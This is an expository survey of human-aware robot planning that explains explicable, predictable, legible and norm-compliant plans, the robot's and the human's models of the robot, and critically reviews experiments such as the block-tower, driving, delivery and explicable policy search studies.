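# Explicable, legible and norm-adhering robot plans

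## The robot's model and the human's model of the robot

Human-aware planning is a branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a robot planning its own actions can take account of the people around it. One strand deals with how the robot's behaviour looks to those people. Researchers in this strand try to make plans explicable (close to what an observer expects), legible (quick to reveal the robot's goal) or compliant with the social norms of the setting, and they accept that such plans will often be longer or less efficient.

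Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, illustrate the problem with a robot that is told to darken a room that is too bright. The robot can adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the light bulbs. If it has trouble moving around, breaking the bulbs may well take the least effort. But the person who gave the order may not know about that difficulty, and so may be surprised when the robot breaks them.

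### What a planner works with

A planner is the program that chooses the robot's actions, and it needs a description of the task. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) uses the classical description for most of the book. It has five parts, written $M = \langle F, A, I, G, C \rangle$. $F$ is a list of facts that can be true or false, and a state specifies which of them are true and which are false. $A$ is the set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the robot can perform it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. $I$ is the state the robot starts in, $G$ is the goal, and $C$ gives every action a cost. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from $I$ to a state where $G$ holds. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, and it is optimal if no other plan has a lower cost.

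A goal normally specifies only a few facts and leaves the rest open. For example, the goal "the room is dark" is met whether the room is tidy or has glass on the floor.

Suppose the robot is standing under the lamp with a damaged wheel, so crossing the room costs 10. Flipping the switch costs 1, but the robot must be at the switch to do it. Breaking the bulb costs 3, and the robot can reach it from where it stands. Crossing the room and flipping the switch costs 11 in total, so a planner that works correctly selects breaking the bulb. A designer could have put a high cost on breakage, but designers have to anticipate each such problem beforehand.

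Classical plans assume that an action always has the same result. Where chance plays a part, researchers use a Markov decision process (MDP). Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025), in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, give the standard definition: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ for the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward for each such step, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A fixed sequence of actions is of little use here, since the robot cannot know which state it will land in. It needs a policy, which says what to do in every state. The measure of a policy is its return, the discounted sum of rewards that it earns on average:

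$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t \,\middle|\, S_0 = s\right]$$

The optimal policy has the highest return from every state.

### Two models of one robot

All of this describes the robot's model, $M_R$, which contains the states, actions, effects, costs and goal that the robot plans with. The person in the room also has a model of the robot, usually written $M_R^H$, which consists of their beliefs about its abilities, costs and goal. Their expectations of the robot follow from this model.

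In the example, the person doesn't know about the bad wheel. In their model, crossing the room costs 1, so using the switch costs 2 and breaking the bulb still costs 3. They therefore expect the robot to go to the switch. The two models have the same goal, actions and costs except for the cost of crossing, but that difference is enough to change which plan is optimal. In *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati state more generally that problems arise when $M_R$ and $M_R^H$ diverge in such a way that their optimal plans may differ. Many differences are harmless. If the bad wheel had raised the cost of crossing only to 1.5, using the switch would still have been optimal in both models, and the robot would have done what the person expected.

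This kind of surprise is weak evidence of whether the robot did well. Sreedharan and his co-authors point out that a toddler who makes an optimal chess move would surprise us too, because the move does not fit what we believe about toddlers.

The same scheme applies when actions have uncertain outcomes. *Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2023) treats both models as MDPs that share their states and actions but may differ in the transition probabilities, the rewards and the discount factor. It also assumes a rational observer, for whom a policy is more expected the higher its return in $M_R^H$. This assumption lets a planner compute what the observer expects, but it is a strong one. Sreedharan and colleagues concede that most work in the field assumes people are perfectly rational, whereas a real observer may fail to work out the best plan.

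*Explicable Policy Search*, by Gong and Zhang, gives an example in which the robot's and the human's models differ in their transition probabilities. On a calm day, a drone flies almost straight to its destination, as an observer on the ground expects. Then a heavy wind that the observer does not know about makes the straight flight impossible. The drone could fly a smooth curve, which suits it better because it has fewer sharp turns, or a zigzag, which the observer would probably find closer to the usual line. So even when a robot cannot behave as expected, it may still be able to choose a less surprising alternative.

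The robot needs its own model, $M_R$, because the behaviour people expect under $M_R^H$ may be impossible for it or far too inefficient. Sreedharan and colleagues use the human's model to guide planning but never treat it as infallible. The robot has to find a plan that works in $M_R$ and also looks reasonable in $M_R^H$, and much of the literature is about methods for balancing the two.

The robot also always has to estimate $M_R^H$, which Zhang and colleagues stress is hidden and may differ from $M_R$ without limit, even in the concepts it uses. For example, a person may see "collecting" where the robot's model lists a dozen separate movements. In a household or on a factory floor, a designer can often write the estimate down, since people there broadly agree on how a task should go. In search and rescue, a human commander and a robot may begin with the same map, but their models may diverge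 as the robot's sensors detect collapsed walls. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) uses a more modest model. It assumes that people expect an action because it follows from the order they gave, because it usually accompanies another action (a robot that opens a door will probably go through it), or because they have seen the sequence before. The model is just a table that lists, for each action, the actions a given user would expect next. Each user can have a separate table, but it doesn't capture why they expect those actions.

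### What earlier planners left out

Planners took people into account well before anyone worked on $M_R^H$. *A Human-Aware Robot Task Planner* (Cirillo, Karlsson and Saffiotti, 2009) describes a planner that starts with several guesses about what a person will do over the coming hours, each with a probability, and produces a policy that depends on what the robot observes the person doing. In one scenario, a robotic vacuum cleaner must clean every room of an apartment and return to its charging station without ever being in the same room as the resident.

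To keep out of a resident's way, a robot vacuum cleaner needs a model of where they will be and for how long. It doesn't need a model of what the resident thinks of it, so it could avoid them all day and still baffle them, for instance by abandoning a half-clean room because it forecasts that they are about to walk in. Zhang and colleagues call their own modelling "one level deeper", since the robot must also represent itself as the person sees it. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) uses a psychological term for this, second-order theory of mind. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and aims to others, and the second-order kind concerns what others believe about oneself. An October 2026 review, *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, still separates the robot's model of its own behaviour from the person's model of the robot.

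A robot that works alongside a person needs both kinds of model, one to avoid getting in the person's way and the other to behave in ways the person understands.

### Explicable, predictable, legible

For some years researchers used "explicable", "legible", "predictable" and "transparent" with overlapping and at times contradictory meanings. Zhang and colleagues themselves remark that what an earlier paper on robot motion called legibility resembles what they call predictability. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, a survey that appeared at the planning conference ICAPS in 2019, sorted the terms out, and most later work follows their definitions:

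- **Explicability** is how close a plan is to what the observer expects, given a goal that the observer takes the robot to have. (In AI ethics the word means something else, roughly that people can understand an AI system and hold someone accountable for it.)
- **Predictability** is how surely an observer who knows the goal can anticipate the rest of the behaviour.
- **Legibility** is how early and how surely an observer who does not know the goal can infer it from the behaviour.

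The survey illustrates them with a robot that travels across a grid and cannot go backwards. In the explicability example, the observer knows the goal, and one plan goes straight to it. A detour is better under the robot's own model, because the robot's arm sticks out and might hit a wall on the direct route. The observer has not thought about the arm, so they find the straight plan explicable and the detour pointless.

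To illustrate predictability, suppose the goal lies one cell to the right of the robot and two cells up. There are three shortest routes: right-up-up, up-right-up and up-up-right. All three are explicable because they are optimal in the observer's model. If the robot moves right first, only one way of finishing remains, so the observer knows the rest of the route. If it moves up first, two remain, so its behavior is explicable but not yet predictable. The predictability score in Sreedharan and colleagues is proportional to one over the number of completions still open in $M_R^H$, so moving right first scores twice as high as moving up first.

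The detour around the wall is the reverse case, a plan that becomes predictable without becoming explicable. Because the robot cannot turn back, the observer can predict the rest of the route exactly once the robot has set off, even though they would never have expected the route as a whole. This can only happen after the robot has started moving. Before that, the observer has only their own expectations to go on, so any plan they can predict then must be explicable.

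In the legibility example, the grid has three possible goals, and the observer does not know which one the robot is heading for. The first move of the legible plan reveals the goal, while all three goals stay likely through the opening moves of the other plan. Researchers on robot motion have developed a formula that gives higher scores to motions that reveal the goal early, and the robot may have to leave its shortest path to score well.

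All three properties come in degrees and can change while the robot acts. A plan's first actions may look senseless but make sense a few steps later. Legibility matters mostly before the plan is finished, since an observer can usually infer the goal from the final state.

Under the first definition, the goal that the observer assumes need not be the robot's real goal. Chakraborti and colleagues note that a robot's plan would still count as explicable if the robot were doing something else altogether and achieved the expected goal along the way. A high explicability score is therefore weak evidence about the robot's real goal.

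The definitions need adjusting when outcomes are uncertain, because an observer can no longer expect one exact route. Lepers and colleagues have the observer bet at every step on the robot's next action or next state, and they measure predictability by how often the best bet would fail. For explicability, they follow earlier work and give the observer the extra hypothesis that the robot is acting at random. Explicable behaviour keeps the probability of that hypothesis low. This is close to the survey's idea when there is a single known goal, but it is more lenient when several goals are possible, because behaviour that clearly serves any one of them counts as explicable.

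### Rules that a group shares

Explicability depends on one observer's beliefs, whereas a social norm is a rule of conduct that members of a group follow and expect one another to follow. A plan can therefore meet the observer's expectations and still break a norm.

*Grandpa Hates Robots* (Köckemann, Pecora and Karlsson, 2014) sets rules for four robots in an imaginary house with twenty rooms and a family of twelve. Some rules apply to everybody, such as the rule that no robot may enter an occupied bathroom. Others depend on who is there. Robots should avoid places where someone who dislikes them is present, and they should not interrupt people who are easily distracted. They should also not work where someone is sleeping, though the planner may override this rule by accepting a "social cost". If the person is a light sleeper, the planner may not override it. The bathroom rule is what people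 ordinarily mean by a norm. The rule about the person who dislikes robots is closer to a courtesy toward one individual, although the two can look much the same in a planner. *Too Cool for School* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2014) made social norms an explicit input to human-aware planning, and researchers have since developed many more ways to encode them.

The difference between a norm and an expectation is clearest when someone breaks the norm. If a robot rolls into the occupied bathroom every morning at eight, the family will fully expect it after two weeks. The behaviour is then explicable, and even predictable, but it is as much a breach as it was on the first day. Conversely, a robot that follows a house rule may puzzle a visitor who has never heard of the rule, but the rule still applies.

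Norm compliance depends on the robot's actions as well as the state they lead to. In the darkened room example, flipping the switch and smashing the bulb both achieve the goal "the room is dark", but smashing the bulb breaks a rule against destroying people's property, whatever state the room ends up in.

In practice, norms and expectations overlap a good deal, since people mostly expect others to follow the rules. Designers can therefore estimate $M_R^H$ from the customs of a household or the protocols of a factory, as Sreedharan and colleagues suggest. This works only if the observer knows those customs and believes they apply to robots.

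### What people expect and what they want

Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish a person's preferences, meaning what they want the robot to do, from their expectations, meaning what they think it will do. Preferences are constraints on the plan because the robot is there to serve the person. Expectations concern only whether the plan fits the person's picture of the robot.

The survey's example, based on a household scenario from Köckemann and colleagues, is a robot that doesn't vacuum while elderly residents are asleep. The residents might not want the noise while they sleep, or they might believe that nobody would design a robot to vacuum at odd hours. The robot would wait in either case, so an observer couldn't tell which attitude it was accommodating. The survey suggests that the distinction may not matter for an algorithm.

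The distinction between what people expect a robot to do and what they want it to do matters when the two differ. The owner of a clumsy robot may fully expect it to knock over the umbrella stand but would much rather it didn't. Someone else might be delighted if the robot cleared the table unasked, but would never have expected it to. A robot that tries only to match expectations will knock over the stand and leave the table uncleared.

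The difference between what people expect and what they like also affects the evidence. Researchers learn what people expect by asking them, and a participant asked to judge a robot's plan may well answer with what they like. Chakraborti and colleagues admit that two early experiments are "noticeably susceptible" to this confusion. Several of them worked on those experiments, which makes the admission more credible. In one, by Zhang and colleagues, people labelled each of a robot's actions with the task it seemed to serve, or left it blank if it made no sense to them. The other, *Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016), collected people's feedback on a simulated car and a physical delivery robot and found that plans computed to be explicable scored higher than the robot's optimal plans. Those scores probably reflect expectation to some extent, but we can't tell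 from the design how much of the gain came from participants liking the plans more.

In later work, Gong and Zhang propose a more careful question. They would show people pairs of behaviours and ask which is more expected, whereas the usual method in machine learning is to ask which is better. This wording helps, but it does not fully separate expectation from preference, because in their set-up a person's expectation depends partly on that person's own reward function, which may include personal tastes.

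Gong and Zhang (2020) note in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* that methods for learning people's preferences generally assume that those people understand how the robot works. Two people with the same preferences will approve of different driving if one of them wrongly believes that the car brakes poorly. An algorithm that attributes their approval to preference alone can learn the opposite of what the mistaken person wants.

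## Planning toward the behaviour a person expects

In the darkened-room example, breaking the bulb costs the robot 3 and using the switch costs it 11, but the person expects it to use the switch. Explicable planning adds a further cost for departing from what the person expects. Zhang and colleagues proposed the objective that later work has mostly built on:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \text{cost}(\pi) + \alpha \cdot \text{dist}(\pi, \pi^{H})$$

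Here $\pi$ is a plan that the robot can carry out according to $M_R$, $\pi^{H}$ is the plan that the observer expects, and $\text{dist}$ measures how different the two are. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much extra cost the robot should accept to be less surprising. Suppose the distance is 0 for using the switch and 1 for breaking the bulb. Breaking the bulb then scores $3 + \alpha$ and using the switch scores 11, so the robot uses the switch if $\alpha$ is above 8.

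*Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (November 2025) still describes the aim as reducing the distance between the robot's model and the user's model of the robot. The objective above compares plans instead of models, so it ignores harmless differences between the two models.

The robot's own costs are known, so handling the first term is ordinary planning. The second term is harder because the expected plan exists only in someone's head. For simple movements, a designer can often assume that people expect a roughly straight line. Tasks have no such default, and how people interpret a task may depend on more than the path. Zhang and colleagues point out that people will interpret a robot carrying a knife very differently from one carrying a cup, even if both follow the same path.

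Sreedharan and colleagues divide methods for obtaining the second term into model-free and model-based. A model-free method uses people's judgements to learn how expected a plan looks, without representing $M_R^H$ explicitly. A model-based method represents $M_R^H$ explicitly and calculates the expected plan from it.

### Learning how people label a plan

The method of Zhang and colleagues is model-free. It assumes that people make sense of a robot by matching its actions to tasks, so that a series of arm movements becomes "picking up the cup". A person watches the plan one action at a time and gives each action a task label, or leaves the label empty. The plan's explicability is the share of its $N$ actions that have a label:

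$$\theta(\pi) = \frac{\text{number of labelled actions}}{N}$$

In their example, a rover on a small grid has to put a box in a storage area and observe two locations. The available labels are "collect", "store" and "observe". The rover drives to a box and loads it, and the person labels both actions "collect". The storage area is close by, so the person expects the rover to go there next. Instead, it drives towards one of the locations to be observed, so the person labels the move "observe". Then the rover drives straight back. The person can't see any reason for this and leaves the label empty. Three of the four actions so far have a label, which gives a score of 0.75.

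The third action in this example gets full marks even though the person didn't expect it. The score therefore measures whether people can make sense of an action after seeing it, which is a more lenient test than whether they expected it. Zhang and colleagues measure predictability with a separate score. The person also names the task they think will come next, and the score depends on how often they are right.

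People can't label every plan that a robot considers, so a program has to learn to label them. Zhang and colleagues use a conditional random field, a statistical model that labels a whole sequence based on each item's features and the labels next to it. Here, the features are the action's name and the facts that hold after it. They chose the simplest version, a linear chain, which takes little account of what happened earlier in the plan.

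The robot can generate a set of plans with close to the minimum cost, score them with the trained model, and select the one with the best score. Alternatively, it can use the score during the search. At each step, the planner roughly completes the plan, predicts how a person would label it, and combines the score with the estimated cost to decide how to continue.

A planner could raise a score based on the share of labelled actions by adding pointless actions that still get a label. Zhang and colleagues reply that this is unlikely to work because an action's label also depends on its context. In their simulation it can't work at all, because the artificial labeller leaves the label empty whenever an action doesn't shorten the rest of the job. With human labels, whether it works depends on whether the training data contains enough pointless actions for the model to recognise them, and a linear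 chain isn't well suited to detecting a robot that goes in circles.

Zhang and colleagues also used the simulation to test how accurately the model predicts the scores. They gave the rover extra places to visit that the observer didn't know about, so that it seemed to wander. They trained the model on 1,000 examples and tested it on 100 new ones. The predicted scores were generally between 50% and 150% of the true ones. This is a wide margin for judging a single plan, but a rough score can still help to choose between plans. When the rover chose from 20 candidates, the plans with the best predicted scores were clearly more explicable than plans picked at random, which is a weak baseline, and the gap grew with the number of hidden places.

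The test with people used a real robot that built towers out of blocks. The heavy and light blocks looked the same to people, but the robot could tell them apart by their markers, and its planner gave a higher penalty to lifting the heavy ones. In one problem, a heavy block stood on the left side of the table. The optimal plan was to leave it there and put the two light blocks on top of it, whereas the explicable plan moved the heavy block too.

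Zhang and colleagues prepared plans for 23 training problems, all with towers of three blocks, and labelled them by hand. They turned these into about 15,000 training samples by swapping the names of the blocks. They recruited 13 people on campus and showed them videos of the robot solving eight new problems, with towers of three to five blocks. Each person saw a cost-optimal plan and an explicable plan for every problem, labelled the actions, and rated how comprehensible each plan was from 1 to 10.

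| | Explicable plans | Cost-optimal plans |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that people could label | 97.3% | 77.8% |
| Average explicability score | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Average rating (1 to 10) | 9.65 | 6.92 |

The explicability scores and the ratings both differed significantly (p < 0.001), so the method worked on taller towers than those it had learned from. The two measures were also reasonably consistent with each other, so the share of labelled actions reflected people's overall impression of a plan.

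The size of the gap is less informative, because Zhang and colleagues only tested problems in which the most efficient plan was likely to look odd. In 19 of the 23 training problems, the most efficient plan was also the most explicable, so the average gap over ordinary problems would probably be much smaller. They also used just one label, "building tower", so people in effect answered yes or no to whether each action helped to build the tower. The study doesn't show that the method works when people have to sort actions into several tasks, and Zhang and colleagues did not test predictability with people.

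They report how much longer the more understandable plans were for the simulated rover, but not for the towers. In six trials of 100 problems each, they compared an ordinary planner with one that also took the predictability score into account. They put the increase at about 10% in the text, but the averages in the accompanying table are 24.6 steps for the second planner and 23.1 for the ordinary one, an increase of 6.5%. The increases in single trials range from 0.4% to 11.6%. These figures cover only problems where the ordinary plan had low predicted explicability. The ordinary planner was fast but didn't guarantee the shortest plan, so the increase over the shortest possible plan may be larger.

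### Measuring the distance from the expected plan

Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016) use a model-based method in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*. They write $M_R^H$ in the same planning language as $M_R$, with its own preconditions, effects and costs. In one of their examples, a self-driving car changes lanes with sharp, precisely calculated moves. These suit the car because it senses and steers better than a person, but a passenger who assumes it drives the way they do will find the moves reckless.

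Given $M_R^H$, a planner can calculate the expected plans, which are all the plans the observer would consider optimal. The method then compares the robot's plan with the closest expected plan, so the robot is not penalised for choosing one of several equally good plans. It uses three distances, each ranging from 0 to 1.

The action distance compares the sets of actions that the two plans contain, $A(\pi)$ and $A(\pi^{H})$:

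$$\delta_A = 1 - \frac{|A(\pi) \cap A(\pi^{H})|}{|A(\pi) \cup A(\pi^{H})|}$$

Action distance ignores the order of the actions. In the simulation, the car moves into the next lane by performing a "squeeze" action three times. Drivers expect it to switch on its turn signal and then squeeze left three times. If it squeezes left three times and then switches on the signal, both plans contain the same two kinds of action, so the action distance is $1 - 2/2 = 0$, even though signalling after the manoeuvre is useless to other drivers.

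The state-sequence distance catches the fault. It compares the states that the two plans pass through, one by one, applying the same formula to the facts that are true in each state. If one plan is longer than the other, every extra state counts as a difference of 1. To keep the sums simple, suppose that a state records only where the car is and, if it is on, the signal:

| After action | Expected plan | Late-signal plan | Distance |
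|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | old lane, signal on | one third across | 1 |
| 2 | one third across, signal on | two thirds across | 1 |
| 3 | two thirds across, signal on | new lane | 1 |
| 4 | new lane, signal on | new lane, signal on | 0 |

The average is 0.75. A realistic state would contain many other facts that are the same in both plans, such as the positions of parked cars, so the distance would be smaller.

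The causal-link distance compares the reasons for the actions. A causal link connects two actions when one of them makes a fact true that the next one needs. If a car in $M_R^H$ must be signalling before it can change lanes, the expected plan contains a link from the signal to the first squeeze. The late-signal plan lacks this link, so this distance can also detect the fault.

*Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017) compares the costs of plans instead of their steps. It treats a plan as close to the expected one if its cost in $M_R^H$ is close to the lowest possible cost in that model. In the darkened room, the person thinks that using the switch costs 2 and breaking the bulb costs 3, so breaking the bulb is just one unit worse than expected. The action distance between the same two plans is 1, the maximum, because they have no actions in common. Comparing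 costs works well if the observer cares mainly about efficiency, but it will badly underestimate the person's surprise at the broken bulb unless $M_R^H$ includes a high cost for breaking things. It also can't evaluate the late-signal plan if signalling first is a precondition in $M_R^H$, because the observer's model then doesn't allow that plan and gives it no cost.

None of these formulas is evidence of what people think, so Kulkarni and colleagues fitted theirs to human scores. They generated 40 plans for a simulated car, some sensible and some odd, and showed them to 20 people with driving licences. Each person judged about eight plans, marking every action as explicable or not, and a plan's score was the share of its actions marked explicable. They used the resulting 159 samples to train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the score from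 the three distances.

The random forest reached an $R^2$ of 0.90, accounting for about 90% of the variation in the scores. A linear method, which adds up the three distances with fixed weights, reached only 0.54. The paper presents the 0.90 as a measure of fit and does not mention checking it on plans that the model hadn't seen. Random forests can fit a small set of examples very closely, so the accuracy on new plans may have been lower.

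The same drivers answered eight questions in a questionnaire about how a self-driving car should behave, and Kulkarni and colleagues built the majority's answers into the human's model, $M_R^H$. All 20 agreed that the car should signal before changing lanes. The drivers were split on two questions, with 11 choosing one of the answers to each, and the researchers left both out of the model. One was whether the car should signal as soon as it starts to swerve from the centre of its lane, and the other was whether it should always move over for a parked emergency vehicle or only when possible. According to the table, 15 of the 20 drivers wanted the car to wait at a four-way stop until the intersection was clear, but the text gives the opposite answer as the majority's, and the model uses that answer. This may be just a slip in the table, but if it isn't, part of the model represents a minority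 of the drivers.

To control the trade-off, Kulkarni and colleagues set a maximum plan cost rather than a weight, and their program looks for the most explicable plan within that limit. In the darkened room, a robot with a limit of 10 would have to break the bulb, while a robot with a limit of 11 could use the switch. A designer may find this limit easier to set than $\alpha$, since a maximum number of minutes or metres has an obvious meaning.

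A plan's score may go up or down as the plan gets longer. Suppose a car turns left into a parking space, parks, and then switches on its left signal. The first two actions make sense and the plan scores 1, but the pointless signal reduces the score to 2/3. A plan that starts badly may also end up with a good score. The program therefore keeps searching after its first solution and works through all plans without loops that stay within the limit, returning better ones as it finds them. This could take very long on large problems, but the user can stop the search at any time and take the best plan so far.

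The researchers tested the method on 13 new driving problems with 10 raters. The explicable plans scored higher than the cost-optimal plans on all 13. On six problems, the explicable plan was also cost-optimal. Each of these had several cost-optimal plans, and an ordinary planner does not take into account which one looks sensible. On the other seven, the explicable plan had a higher cost.

The second experiment used a Fetch robot, a wheeled machine with one arm, to deliver drinks, parcels and electronic devices on a tray. The most efficient plan was often to carry a drink and a device together, but the cup could tip and spill onto the device. The explicable plan was to deliver them separately, which required more trips. With 40 training samples, the random forest reached an $R^2$ of 0.75. Nine people then rated plans for eight new problems and gave the explicable plans higher scores. They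 gave the lowest scores to plans in which the robot stacked cups on top of devices.

In this experiment the explicable plans always had a higher cost when there were drinks to deliver. But the extra trips may have been worth making regardless of what people expected. The human's model assigned a high cost to carrying drinks and devices together because a spill could damage the devices. If spills are a real risk, the robot's own model was faulty, and following people's expectations corrected for the error. In other cases, Hanni and colleagues warn, the behaviour people expect can be unsafe.

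In the delivery experiment, an expert wrote the human's model without a questionnaire, based on the usual expectations of robots with a similar shape. This is convenient, but people's ideas about a robot vary with its appearance. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), researchers showed people pictures of three household robots, from less to more human-like, and asked what explanations they would expect from them. The more human-like the robot looked, the more the expected explanations referred to mental capacities. The study was about explanations, not actions, so it doesn't prove that people would expect different plans, but it suggests that a designer shouldn't simply reuse a model of the observer when the robot's body changes.

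### When outcomes are uncertain

Both methods compare one plan with another, and this breaks down when the same action can have different results. Gong and Zhang extended explicable planning to such cases in 2022 with a method they call explicable policy search. It also allows for continuous states and actions, such as the exact speed and direction of a vehicle. The robot maximises its return minus a penalty for unexpected behaviour:

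$$\max_{\pi}\ V^{\pi} - \lambda \, D_{KL}\left(p_A \,\|\, p_A^H\right)$$

The weight $\lambda$ has the same role as $\alpha$. The penalty compares two probability distributions over trajectories, where a trajectory $\tau$ is one complete run of states and actions. $p_A(\tau)$ is the probability that the robot actually produces this run, and $p_A^H(\tau)$ is its probability according to the observer. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

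$$D_{KL}\left(p_A \,\|\, p_A^H\right) = \sum_{\tau} p_A(\tau) \log \frac{p_A(\tau)}{p_A^H(\tau)}$$

Suppose an observer expects a robot to pass a table on the left with probability 0.7 and on the right with probability 0.3. If the robot follows these probabilities, both ratios are 1 and the divergence is 0. The divergence is $\log(1/0.7) \approx 0.36$ if the robot always passes on the left and $\log(1/0.3) \approx 1.20$ if it always passes on the right.

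Gong and Zhang think a behaviour should count as less explicable if it happens either more or less often than the observer expects. They therefore reject the simpler option of rewarding the robot for doing whatever the observer thinks is most likely, which would make it always pass on the left. Their view is reasonable for someone who sees the robot every day, but a person who watches it pass the table only once can't tell whether it always passes on the left or does so 70% of the time.

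To calculate the divergence, the robot would need to know what results the observer expects from each action, $T^H$, and which actions the observer expects it to choose, $\pi^H$. Both are hidden, and learning them separately from people's feedback takes too much data to be practical. Gong and Zhang's solution is to learn only their combined effect, because that is all the formula needs. They call it the surrogate reward:

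$$u_H(s_t, a_t) = \log T^H(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) + \log \pi^H(a_t \mid s_t)$$

It is high when the observer expects both the action and its result, and low when either would come as a surprise.

The program learns this reward by asking people which of two short segments of behaviour, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, is more expected. The method assumes that the probability of choosing the first segment is

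$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{U_1}}{e^{U_1} + e^{U_2}}$$

where $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the surrogate rewards added up over each segment. If the totals are 2 and 1, people should choose the first segment about 73% of the time. A neural network adjusts its estimate of $u_H$ until these probabilities fit the answers as closely as possible. To save people's time, the program mostly asks about pairs for which it is unsure of the answer.

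The robot then adds $\lambda u_H$ to its ordinary reward and learns a policy for the total. The derivation also produces two terms that reward randomness, one in the robot's choices and the other in the environment. The second term draws the robot toward places where outcomes are less certain, because its choices there make less difference to what the observer sees. This is an odd incentive for a robot that works near people.

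Gong and Zhang first tested the method on simulated navigation tasks with an artificial observer on a seven-by-seven map. In two of the tasks, the observer wrongly believes that the robot slips easily on ice and has no trouble with sand, when in fact it handles ice well. When the sand was likely to trap the robot, it took the icy route despite the observer's expectation. When crossing the sand would only lower its return somewhat, it took the sandy route, and its average return was 92.4, compared with 93.3 for a robot that considered only its task. How far the robot follows the observer's expectation therefore depends on how much return it would lose by doing so.

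The explicability scores in these tests are harder to interpret. The score is defined as the negative of the divergence, so it can't be higher than 0, but the table of results contains scores above 90, and nearly every method's score is close to its return. The scores must include something besides the divergence, so the robot's routes are better evidence. Gong and Zhang also chose $\lambda$ by hand, between 2.0 and 2.8, to bring out the differences in behaviour.

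They then ran a study with people, using a simulated car on a highway. The car in front suddenly slows down on a road slippery with sleet. On a dry road, drivers would brake. In sleet, steering into the next lane works better, but people used to dry roads may not take this into account. Of the 14 people who provided valid training data, 12 expected braking to be effective in sleet.

Gong and Zhang used these people's pairwise judgements to train one car with their own method, explicable policy search, and another that learned only from the judgements. A third car optimised only the task reward, which was based on how important participants said speed, distance and lane keeping were. It steered away immediately. The car that learned only from the judgements braked, stayed in its lane and got dangerously close to the car in front. The car trained with explicable policy search braked first,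 as people expected, and then changed lanes.

Another 11 people rated the three cars from 1 to 10. The car that braked and then changed lanes averaged 7.6, the one that only braked 5.9, and the one that steered immediately 5.0. The difference among the three was statistically significant (p = 0.037), but Gong and Zhang don't report whether the best car was significantly better than each of the others. They also treated the 33 ratings as independent, although each person rated all three cars. The result is encouraging, but it comes from 11 people and a single traffic situation.

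In a successor, *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, Hanni, Montaño and Zhang (2025) handle the trade-off with limits instead of a weight in a summed objective, much as Kulkarni and colleagues had done for the cost of a plan. They argue that the weight is hard to choose and that no weight guarantees a given level of task performance. Their method takes the surrogate reward as given, so it doesn't make it easier to find out what people expect. They tested it in simulations and in one robot demonstration, but did not run a study in which people rated the behaviour.

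### Assumptions about the observer

All of this work needs an observer whose expectations a program can calculate or learn, and it simplifies people in order to get one.

Kulkarni and colleagues assume that people expect an optimal plan. This is plausible for a lane change, which has only a few steps, but less so for a delivery robot with ten stops. Few people can find the shortest route by looking at a map, and many would expect the robot to go to the nearest remaining stop each time. A planner that assumes a rational observer would treat the shortest route as the expected one, and people would still wonder why the robot had skipped the nearest stop.

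Gong and Zhang make the less strict assumption that people are "noisily rational", meaning they usually expect good behaviour but make random errors. This doesn't cover errors that always go in the same direction. It can still fit the drivers who trusted their brakes in sleet, because a person can reason correctly from a false belief, and the surrogate reward is designed to account for false beliefs. The difficulty is bias in the reasoning itself, which Gong and Zhang list among the cases that still need work. An earlier version of the work, *Explicable Policy Search via Preference-Based Learning under Human Biases*, warns that biases can distort people's feedback and lead the robot away from its original purpose.

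Labelling has an advantage here because the people in the tower study could label an action for any reason they liked, and the model would learn the pattern whether or not it was rational. But this advantage appears only when people provide the labels. In the rover simulation, the artificial labeller checks every action against a newly calculated plan, which makes it more consistent than any human observer.

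The methods also assume that the observer knows the robot's goal. In the tower study, people knew that the robot was building a tower of a certain height, and Kulkarni and colleagues told the drivers where the car was going. In the rover simulation, by contrast, the rover had places to visit that the observer didn't know about, and its trips there looked like aimless wandering. Zhang and colleagues present this as a test of differences between $M_R$ and $M_R^H$, but the two models differed only in the goal, so the simulation doesn't test what happens when the observer is wrong about the robot's abilities or costs.

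A robot's plan can be explicable to one person in a home and puzzling to another, even if they agree about everything the robot can do, because only one of them may know its goal. In an example from *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, a person who has told a robot to clean the kitchen expects it to go there, but someone who comes home ten minutes later has not heard the order and has no such expectation.

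Explicable policy search also assumes that people's beliefs stay the same while they watch the robot. Gong and Zhang consider this reasonable for deep-seated biases but not for people who simply lack information. Someone who sees the car skid once will probably stop expecting the brakes to work. The belief-desire-intention robot does update its estimate of the user over time. When it is about to do something the user doesn't expect, it explains the action and adds it to that user's list of expected actions. This assumes that one explanation is enough, which is optimistic.

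Finally, these studies use data from a group to represent an individual. Gong and Zhang suggest that their method could tune a car to its owner, but in their study one group of people provided the training data and a different group rated the result. Kulkarni and colleagues also used new raters, and they chose what the model contained by majority vote. The majority answers to separate questions do not necessarily add up to the views of a typical person. On the six questions they kept, between 75% and 100% of the drivers chose the more popular answer. If the answers were independent, only about a third of drivers would agree with the majority on all six.

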